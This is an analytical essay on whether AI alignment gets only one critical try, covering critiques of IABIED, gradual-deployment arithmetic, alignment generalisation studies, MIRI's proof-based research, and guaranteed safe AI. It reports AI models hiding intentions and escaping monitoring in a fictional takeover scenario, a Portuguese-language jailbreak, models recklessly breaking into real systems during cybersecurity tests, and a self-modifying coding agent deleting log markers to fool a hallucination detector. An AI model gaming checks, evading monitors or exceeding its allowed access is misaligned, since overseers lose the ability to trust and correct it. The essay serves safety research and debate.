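In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier agreed that she had been wrong to treat the classic intelligence explosion as essential to the book's argument. She still thought the argument needed some radical discontinuity, and pointed to the book's fictional takeover, in which a company called Galvanic leaves a new model, Sable, to think overnight for sixteen hours. Sable finds a way around its training and escapes, and its reasoning takes a form that Galvanic's monitoring tools can't interpret.

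A defender of the book replied that earlier models in the story had similar thoughts but were not clever enough to act on them successfully. In any continuous story, some model has to be the first to succeed. The defender also thought the technical advances behind Sable were no larger than those between real generations of models. The book's *Resources for Part II* says that the scenario is not a prediction.

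Collier is right that Galvanic's monitoring fails abruptly, but that doesn't show that the argument requires an abrupt failure. Monitoring could get a little worse with each generation until it misses the one plan that matters. The book describes a real safety measure that failed after a small change in circumstances. Companies trained their models in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users found that asking in Portuguese helped them get around the training. This supports the book's warning that safety training can be shallow. But users found the gap while the harm was still limited, which is how gradualists expect people to learn.

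By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed mainly about how confident anyone could be. Collier said she would accept that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. A defender of the book agreed that it does not prove this outcome is certain. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research was somewhat sympathetic to the claim that everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, but he objected that the book often leaves out the condition about techniques.

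The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar point in the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He expected people to do more alignment research before the critical try, with help from AI systems that approach human ability and perhaps with extra time gained by controlling those systems. He asked how anyone could be sure that this would not be enough. He put the risk of an AI takeover somewhere between 1% and 40%, and favoured many partial measures over relying entirely on a global halt.

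Having only one try does not by itself make failure likely. People who can take an exam only once have a good chance of passing if the practice papers resemble it, but a poor chance otherwise.

### Smaller steps between generations

Barak, who teaches at Harvard and works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks aligning earlier models will be similar to aligning the first powerful AI. He expects a long series of models, each slightly more capable than the last and trusted with slightly more. In his version of the Bob story, Bob starts as an intern, becomes a manager, and then runs a town and a province before anyone makes him dictator. To surprise everyone at the end, Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly in every job while making mistakes in all his other work. Barak considers this possible but very unlikely, and expects people to see larger and larger failures along the way.

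Some invented numbers make the benefit of small steps clearer. Suppose a safety method that works on one model has a 30% chance of failing on a model ten times as capable. If developers make that jump all at once and the new model is able to take over, they run the whole 30% risk with no chance to recover. Now suppose they cover the same distance in ten equal steps. If the risk is spread evenly, the chance of failure at each step is

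1 − 0.7^(1/10) ≈ 3.5%.

If the method fails at an early step, people can repair it. Only the step that produces the first model able to take over is critical, so the risk falls from 30% to 3.5%.

This assumes that people notice the early failures. Another commenter on Barak's essay described a case in which they would not. Let X be the level of ability at which an AI can reliably hide bad intentions, and let Y be the much higher level at which AIs could take over. Every model between X and Y looks safe, whether or not the safety method still works. If Y is ten times X, people are back to a tenfold jump and a 30% risk, however many models they build in between. Studying models below X may also be a poor guide to those above it, since an AI that is bad at hiding its intentions may differ in other ways from one that is good at it.

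The calculation also covers only the first dangerous model, but every later one has to be safe as well, so in this respect talk of a single critical try understates the problem. Ten more steps with a 3.5% risk each would bring the total back to 30%, unless the safe AIs already in use could detect or contain a bad one.

Whether an AI would wait before trying to take over depends on what it wants. An AI with only a 10% chance of success might try anyway if it expected people to replace it with a model that had other goals. Nine times out of ten, such an attempt would fail and give people an unmistakable warning. An AI that expected its replacements to share its goals could wait for them. Barak doubts that a model would care so much about taking over, and identify so closely with later models, that it would hide its intentions for several generations.

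Y may also rise over time. Barak expects people to use each generation of AI to strengthen their defences and to study how to control the next one. Collier makes the related point that no particular level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because success also depends on the opposition. Biologists told her that the kind of bioengineering in MIRI's scenarios would need many slow real-world experiments. She therefore expects a wide range of systems that outperform human experts but can't defeat humanity.

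Another participant in the discussion of Harms's post rejected the idea of a first dangerous system, using an analogy to genetic engineering. If genetic engineering kept improving, engineered people would eventually surpass everyone else, but they would gradually get more of the important jobs and wealth, and no single generation would be "the superhuman" that seized power. If AI gains influence in this way, people can release imperfect systems, watch what goes wrong and fix the next version.

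A reply explained that this comment assumes people can contain a failure at every level of AI ability, including the highest, in which case there is no critical try. If at some level they can't, there is still a critical try, although by then people might be well enough prepared to get it right.

A gradual transfer of power is also dangerous, because people might lose the ability to reverse it long before any AI openly took over. One reader noted that much of the stock market's value already depended on AI, and that people were using this as an argument against restricting AI. Barak concedes that even if gradual progress gives people several tries, they might explain away each failure and end up having had "many shots and missed them all".

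The pace still matters because people need time to learn from each step. Barak cited METR's time horizon, which was growing about fourfold a year according to 2025 figures. A 64-fold increase takes three years at that rate, and less than two at the faster rate METR reported in November 2026.

### Do safety lessons carry over?

Researchers can't yet study an AI that could take over, but they can check whether alignment training works in situations it didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic did this with older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested how the model itself behaved in fictional dilemmas, and its misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and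 why.

The result supports Barak, because training on giving advice carried over to acting under temptation, which is quite different. But Kutasov and colleagues also trained models directly on cases like those in the test, and these models improved on the test without improving in separate audits. This suggests that a developer who learns from failure as people usually picture it, by noticing a fault and training it away, may remove the evidence of a problem without fixing it. Teaching the model something broader than the observed failure was more promising.

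In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less hopeful summary in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which found that some kinds of training generalise and others don't. But if training often fails to carry over between ordinary situations, people have less reason to trust it in a situation that no model has yet faced.

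Lindsey's team had also found that translating a model's internal activity into text partly gets around the difficulty. Anthropic already uses monitors based on this method. If they worked well enough, people could look for bad intentions directly instead of judging a model's intentions by its behaviour. The team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Researchers often don't know why a model misbehaves, which makes it harder to tell whether a fix will last. Collier had written that chatbots' flattery is understandable because it keeps people engaged and makes the models more profitable. A MIRI employee, commenting on Harms's post, argued that the cause is less well understood than that. The leading theory is that models learn to flatter because the people who rate their answers like it. In a 2023 study, researchers used a model trained on human ratings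 to score answers, then picked the highest-scoring ones. Under this theory, that should have increased all three kinds of flattery they measured, but only one increased.

METR came closest to assessing the evidence as a whole. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. It also found Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

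This is the strongest recent evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's position. If models are safe mainly because they are weak, their good record is little evidence that stronger ones will be safe, whether those arrive in a month or in ten years. But METR found only that nobody could confidently rule out misalignment, not that the models were waiting for a chance to take over. Better methods might make it possible to do so while the models are still weak.

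People have also had early warnings of the kind Barak predicted. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The harm was limited enough for people to investigate and respond. METR examined the largest incident, OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and California sued OpenAI over its safeguards.

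These incidents count against the idea that AI will give no sign of trouble before it is too late. They are weaker evidence that people can catch an AI that is trying to hide, since these models apparently weren't trying to. It is also too early to say how much the companies learned. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models by November, and a few months without another break-in would not show that they had fixed the cause.

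### What would settle the question

Nobody can fully test an AI that might take over without giving it the chance to do so. But experiments on weaker models could show whether Barak or Yudkowsky is closer to right about how well lessons from those models carry over to stronger ones.

Participants in the debate over Barak's essay suggested evidence that would change their minds. One wanted either near-zero failures on today's safety tests before companies built anything stronger, or a complete explanation of how GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, works. Another warned that companies aiming for zero failures would treat any fall in the failure rate as progress, even if the remaining failures were the ones that mattered. A complete explanation also seems far off, since Lindsey's team has moved away from trying to explain whole networks.

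A more direct test would look for the level of capability at which an AI can hide its intentions. With each new generation of models, one group of researchers could train a hidden goal into a model and ask a second group to find it. If the second group kept succeeding as models approached the ability to do serious damage, gradual progress would give people real chances to correct mistakes. If it began to fail while models were still far from that point, good behavior in later generations would add little reassurance. The main weakness is that a goal trained in on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one that develops on its own.

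Developers could also settle on a safety method for one generation of AI, write down how often they expect it to fail on the next, and then apply it unchanged. Comparing the predictions with the results would show whether they understand the method or are just repairing it each time. But they would have few generations to test it on. If each step had the same independent chance of failure, ten successes in a row would rule out a failure rate above about 26% per step with 95% confidence. To justify a much lower figure, developers would also need to understand why the method works.

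## Can proof give the assurance that testing cannot?

If people get only one try with a dangerous AI, passing tests may not be enough to make them confident in it. Proof looks like the natural alternative because it covers cases that nobody has tried. For example, a chip that multiplies two 64-bit numbers can receive 2^128 pairs. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take around 10^22 years, but engineers can prove beforehand that the design gives the right answer for every pair. MIRI hoped that mathematics could support similar confidence in a machine's reasoning. Outside reviewers doubted that MIRI's theorems would apply to real AI, and MIRI has since moved most of its effort elsewhere.

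### What a proof covers and what it assumes

A safety proof shows that any system fitting a model of the machine and its surroundings has a certain property, which is a formal version of what people want. To conclude that the real machine is safe, people must also believe that the model is accurate and that the property is the right one.

In MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Muehlhauser used cryptography to explain these gaps. In 1979 Michael Rabin published a code based on a large number n, the product of two secret primes. The sender squares the message, divides by n and sends the remainder. Reading the message means finding a square root, and Rabin proved that anyone who could do this efficiently could also factor n. Mathematicians believe factoring large numbers is hard but have not proved it.

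Ron Rivest, another cryptographer, soon pointed out that an attacker might trick the code's owner into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. Suppose n is 77. The attacker squares 10 to get 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77, and asks the owner to decrypt 23. It has four square roots, 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the owner can't tell which one the attacker started from. If the owner replies with 32, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 22 and finds the largest number that divides both 22 and 77, which is 11. The attacker has now factored 77 and can read every message.

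Rabin's proof was correct, but it covered an attacker who sees only encrypted messages, and Rivest's attacker could do more. Other attackers measure how much power a computer uses while it decrypts, which a mathematical description of the code leaves out. Some proofs are wrong. In 2007 a group of cryptographers published a signature scheme with a proof of its security, and two years later another group broke the scheme. The four-page proof of one theorem contained an error that nobody had noticed.

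| What must be true | How it can fail | Can a computer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is valid | The signature scheme's proof had an error | Yes, if people write the proof formally |
| The model fits the machine and its surroundings | Power use reveals the secret key | No, this takes measurement and testing |
| The property is the one people want | Rabin's property ignored chosen messages | No, people have to judge |

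Suppose engineers are 99.9999% sure that a proof is valid, 95% sure of the model and 90% sure of the property. The chance that at least one of the three is wrong is then between 10% and about 15%, and a more careful proof would hardly change it. A proof can therefore give the reliability Fallenstein wanted, one error in 100 billion changes, only where engineers have an almost perfect model, as they do for a chip's logic.

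Muehlhauser accepted that nobody could build an AI that was "provably friendly" in the strongest sense. He thought friendliness would be harder to specify than security, because it involves a lot of philosophy and people are bad at philosophy. He also suggested that engineers might verify only the top layer of an early AI, the part that controls the rest. But his summary of MIRI's message about Friendly AI included the claim, "If we don’t prove it correct, it definitely won’t work." His examples support the claim that proof adds confidence, but they give no reason to think that every unproved AI must fail.

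*The Existential Risk of Math Errors* argues that mathematicians' proofs are unreliable enough to limit how sure anyone can be of any conclusion. It opens with computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about some code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." Tests and proofs catch different mistakes, so engineers who have only one try would want both.

### What outside reviewers made of the theory

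By 2016 MIRI's leaders did not expect to prove that a real AI was safe. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with a reviewer who thought that people probably wouldn't be able to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build. He added that MIRI had no intention of building practical AI out of theorem provers. MIRI was now seeking assurance by trying to understand how an AI reasons, and outsiders had to judge whether its theorems were producing that understanding.

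The reviewer was working for Open Philanthropy, a funder that Karnofsky then ran. MIRI had sent Open Philanthropy five results that it considered among its best from the previous eighteen months. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and the fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's work on a theorem prover that reasons about itself. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed all of them except logical induction. MIRI had asked to keep that result confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, assessed it. The four technical advisers were Christiano, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who later became Anthropic's chief executive.

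Reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with Fallenstein and Kumar's paper as the main exception. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years.

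That last judgement has since become more important. Developers built today's most capable systems with deep learning, well within the twenty years, and these are the conditions in which the advisers expected least from the theory.

One adviser objected that MIRI's theorems described how a reasoner behaves in the long run, when the important question is whether a particular system is behaving sensibly now. The adviser suggested work on Q-learning, a common way to train an AI by reward, as a better example to follow. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. That estimate is often too high by chance, so the system becomes overconfident. Researchers fixed much of this by using one set of estimates to choose an action and another to value it. Soares agreed that this was good research but expected others to do it without MIRI's help.

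Another adviser expected real AI to rely on rules of thumb, which would make problems with formal proof irrelevant. Soares replied that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that doesn't work, the approximation probably won't work well either. This is a fair point about self-reference, which also causes trouble outside logic. But as Soares noted, people trust their own future judgement well enough without having solved the problem in theory.

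A reviewer of a third paper found several gaps in the proof of its main theorem and could not confirm the result, but suspected the proof could be repaired. MIRI published clarifications. Soares had said beforehand that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called this result incorrect. Even researchers who want proofs for safety can leave gaps in them, at least when the proofs are not checked by computer.

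Before the reviews, Yudkowsky had argued that difficult mathematics was the wrong thing to look for. He expected techniques that would work in a safe AI to have very simple cores, which reviewers would think they could have invented themselves. He thought most of the benefit would come from stating problems so clearly that people could see they were unsolved. He may be right, but this makes the research hard to evaluate, because reviewers can't easily tell which simple ideas will matter in twenty years.

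Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. It valued MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem and thought its own assessment might be wrong. In 2017 it gave another $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* says that Open Philanthropy was still sceptical given the balance of its advisers' views.

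### Dewey's estimate

Dewey, who by 2017 led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a fuller assessment of highly reliable agent design that year. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a more detailed case for it, including conversations with MIRI and their advisers. He agreed that some mistakes in an advanced AI could be catastrophic, and that people should worry if they couldn't describe what such an AI was doing in a way that made them confident in it. But he thought there was only about a 20% chance that the research would significantly help people build aligned AI, even if it matured and little other alignment research took place. When he accounted for other research, his estimate fell to about 10%.

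His main reason for the 20% was that he could find no case where a complete formal theory of reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a working AI. The obvious candidate was AIXI, the mathematical description of an ideal agent. Two accomplished researchers told him it had inspired them, which he considered a much weaker benefit. He also took AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm as evidence, since the same people had shown more interest in MIRI's work on corrigibility.

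The drop to 10% came from an alternative that Dewey found more promising, in which developers train an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such an AI could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people would endorse. Researchers would not have to notice and solve every important problem of reasoning beforehand. Dewey admitted that his argument was loose and that little work had been done on it. The argument also assumes that the reasoning people approve of actually produces the AI's decisions.

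Soares answered that basic theory helps in a general way, even if not every theorem has its own use. Bayesian probability, for example, helps engineers understand and justify many practical methods. He also compared early design mistakes to the decision in the 1970s to have the C language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. The choice looked minor, but it was still causing security flaws decades later.

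In the same reply, he conceded that an advanced AI's code did not have to be free of bugs or proved safe to be worth running. He thought a seriously flawed design would most likely produce an AI that didn't work, and that another likely result was an AI misaligned in ways its developers could easily see. Having a single critical try is less frightening if most bad designs fail before anyone reaches it. He worried instead that developers would see the problem but be unable to fix it in time.

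Dewey's figures are one person's judgement, and he expected some of his reasoning to prove mistaken. He also thought MIRI's view had more than a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his own. When the stakes are this high, even a 10% chance of significant help can justify funding a few researchers, and Dewey thought MIRI was about the right size. But a 10% chance is too low to justify relying on theory as the main protection against a failure that nobody could correct.

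### MIRI's own verdict

Soares wrote in 2016 that his "very ambitious" benchmark for MIRI was a fully naturalised AIXI by 2020. AIXI is an exact theory of an ideal agent that stands outside its world, like a player looking at a game on a screen. A fully naturalised version would be an equally exact theory of an ideal agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

In 2017 MIRI added a second line of research, described in its *2018 Update*. Researchers would write software to test their ideas and look for an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains a neural network through many small adjustments that reduce its errors. They wanted a basis for building AI systems whose reasoning people could follow from the start. MIRI also continued its older theoretical work.

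Soares wanted both lines of research to produce what he called "deconfusion", the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He did not expect either to tell anyone directly how to build a safe AI. As a child, for example, he had wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused, but a student today can learn concepts that resolve the puzzle. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, said that without the idea of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would look "mostly inane".

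MIRI also decided to keep most of its new results private by default. Soares mentioned that he had come across a solution to the original version of the tiling problem but was spending little time writing papers. Outsiders therefore had even less to judge than in 2016.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the 2017 project had "largely failed". Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because it was going too slowly for the time they thought remained. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, chosen too hard a problem or started from a flawed theory. MIRI expected to spend about $7.4 million that year, four times its 2016 budget, so a shortage of money was probably not the main problem.

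The failed project was the search for a new foundation, and MIRI went on publishing theory in the older style. But the announcement reports no naturalised AIXI and no other path from theory to a working AI. It also shows how difficult the theorists' task is. If MIRI's argument is right, they have to finish before other people build a powerful AI by other methods, and those people do not need the theory.

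In 2023 MIRI changed its priorities again. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, wrote in MIRI's 2024 strategy update that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-4 had been more impressive than some staff expected, and politicians and the public more receptive to warnings. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) calls "broad public communication and policy change" its new top priority. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better.

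Bourgon reported that Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should not attempt technical alignment with their present mental abilities. They preferred to find ways to make people smarter first and leave alignment to those people. Their colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new priorities and thought research, including more experimental work, remained MIRI's greater strength.

MIRI has continued this approach. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team proposed a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep access to current, safe applications. In May 2026 MIRI repeated its view that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Its 2026 output includes a news service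 called AI StopWatch, a memo on China's willingness to negotiate, and six papers on technical governance, according to its updates page and *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026).

MIRI still believes that people get one critical try at aligning powerful AI and that today's tests can't prepare them for it. It has given up on completing the theory in time, so it now asks governments to postpone that try. This decision is evidence that useful theory is slow to produce, but it is little evidence of whether testing would be enough.

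### Testing each change instead of proving it

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement, and nobody has made a practical one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a self-modifying AI that tests its rewrites instead of proving that they are improvements.

The system starts with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent examines its failures, proposes a change to its own code and produces a modified copy. The copy attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive of versions, any of which may be modified to make the next copy. Keeping weaker versions lets the system return to an idea that looked poor at first.

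After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The system improved the program around the language model, for example with better tools for viewing and editing files, but did not change the model itself.

Testing worked here because the agents ran in isolation, a bad version did no lasting harm, and the archive kept the good ones. MIRI was concerned with changes that nobody could reverse, and an archive doesn't help if a bad version can stop people from using it.

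One agent in the experiments also clearly cheated. The researchers wanted to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tools, so they wrote a detector that looked for special markers in the logs. The agent got a perfect score by removing the markers so that the detector found nothing.

A proof alone would not have prevented this, because choosing the wrong property defeats a proof as easily as a test. If the researchers had asked for a proof that the detector would report no false claims, the cheating agent could have satisfied them, because the statement was true. They needed a property that covered the agent's honesty, but theirs covered only the detector's output.

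### When AI writes the proofs

The labour involved used to be a strong objection to proof. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) described a proof that the core of an operating system behaves as its specification requires. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took about 200,000 lines and twenty person-years. At that rate, nobody could have verified a large AI system, even one made of ordinary code.

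AI can now write much longer proofs. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, 85 times as long as the seL4 proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

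People can trust the result without reading 17 million lines. They can check that the theorem at the end is the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean checks the steps. This nearly removes the risk of an invalid proof. It also lets people use work from an AI they don't trust, because a dishonest AI can't get a false theorem past a sound checker.

Mathematicians agree on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which fits on one line, though no one has proved it. Researchers can state some properties of neural networks just as precisely. Suppose one artificial neuron computes 2a − 3b + 1 and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.2, the output is at least 0.8 − 0.6 + 1 = 1.2 and at most 1.2 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.9. These two lines of arithmetic prove the bounds for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges.

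Researchers can calculate the range of values each layer of a network can produce, and use those ranges to prove, for example, that no tiny change to a picture will make the network label it differently. In large networks the ranges often become too wide to be useful, though proofs that take less effort might help with that. The greater difficulty is that nobody knows how to write "this model is not deceiving its operators" as a statement about the numbers inside the model, and even an AI that can prove almost any theorem would need someone to supply that statement.

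AI could nevertheless revive some of MIRI's old programme. MIRI gave it up partly because the research was too slow. If an AI could settle a conjecture in days, theorists could quickly learn whether a proposed definition works. Soares and Fallenstein expected people to delegate part of the research once machines were capable enough. Theorists would still have to decide which definitions were worth trying, which Soares called deconfusion.

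### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

A newer group of proposals tries to avoid proving anything about the AI's mind. The hope behind them is older, and Self-Aware Systems' *We Can Build Safe Systems Using Mathematical Proof* (2013) called proof the best technique then available for guaranteeing that a system is safe. David Dalrymple developed a version of the idea for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023) suggests combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs.

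*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the approach into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the AI's actions affect the outside world. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that the AI's plan meets the specification according to the model, or that the chance of a violation is below some limit.

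For an AI that controls an electricity grid, the world model would contain the power lines, the generators and the range of possible demand. The specification might forbid any line from carrying more than its rated load. A powerful AI, which nobody has to trust, would then design a control program and prove that the program never overloads a line. The operators would run the program only if the verifier accepted the proof. Fallenstein and Soares used a similar division in 2014, pairing an untrusted part that suggests actions with a simple part that checks proofs.

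This approach suits the new AI mathematicians because it requires a proof that a computer can check. It also makes building the world model the hardest part. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, and that people cannot model or measure most of the physical world accurately enough to turn those proofs into strong guarantees. Modelling a power grid is feasible because engineers built it and know its parts. But to guarantee that a machine for making DNA never produces anything harmful, they would need to know what every possible sequence does in a living body.

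Supporters can reply that a model need not be exact. It can give a range wide enough to include the truth, as the neuron calculation did, and any plan that might cause harm within that range can be rejected. This works if the range covers everything relevant. A cautious model of the grid would allow for storms and broken lines, but it might still leave out the engineer who reads the AI's messages and can be talked into changing the limits. A superintelligent designer's search would find such an omission, just as the search in Bird and Layzell's experiment produced a circuit that used the radio signal.

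Guaranteed safe AI therefore looks most useful for narrow tasks in settings that engineers understand well. That could still matter a great deal, because people could get valuable work from a powerful AI while letting it affect the world only through programs they had checked. They would have to block every other way it could act, whereas a company that sells a general assistant lets it act in many ways. In August 2026 ARIA moved Dalrymple's area of research into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere, according to the agency's page.

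### Results that would change minds

Dewey said that an attempt to apply a complete formal description to a real AI would be most likely to raise his estimate of MIRI's theory. Researchers could try this on current models. They might use a theory of self-trust, such as logical induction, to predict a specific way a model misjudges its own future answers, publish the prediction, and then look for the fault. If they found it and ordinary testers with the same time and budget had missed it, the theory would have provided assurance that testing had not. A fix that followed from the theory and kept working in the next few generations of models would be even stronger evidence.

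Developers could test guaranteed safe AI by publishing the world model, the specification and the promised limit on harm before deploying a system. A separate team would then try to cause harm by any means, including ones the model leaves out. If the attackers succeeded mainly by those means, better proofs would do little to help. Sceptics such as Dickson would have to explain the result if the attackers kept failing as the AI designing the programs grew more capable.

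The 2016 exchange also brought out a disagreement that no theorem can settle. Soares thought he differed from the advisers mainly on how hard alignment would be without a principled understanding of how an AI reasons, and on whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Deep learning came first and MIRI's alternative did not work, which counts against him on the second question. A developer could challenge MIRI on the first by correctly predicting, over several generations of models and without such an understanding, how each trained model would behave under pressures it had never faced. MIRI would answer that none of those models had yet been capable of winning a conflict with humans.
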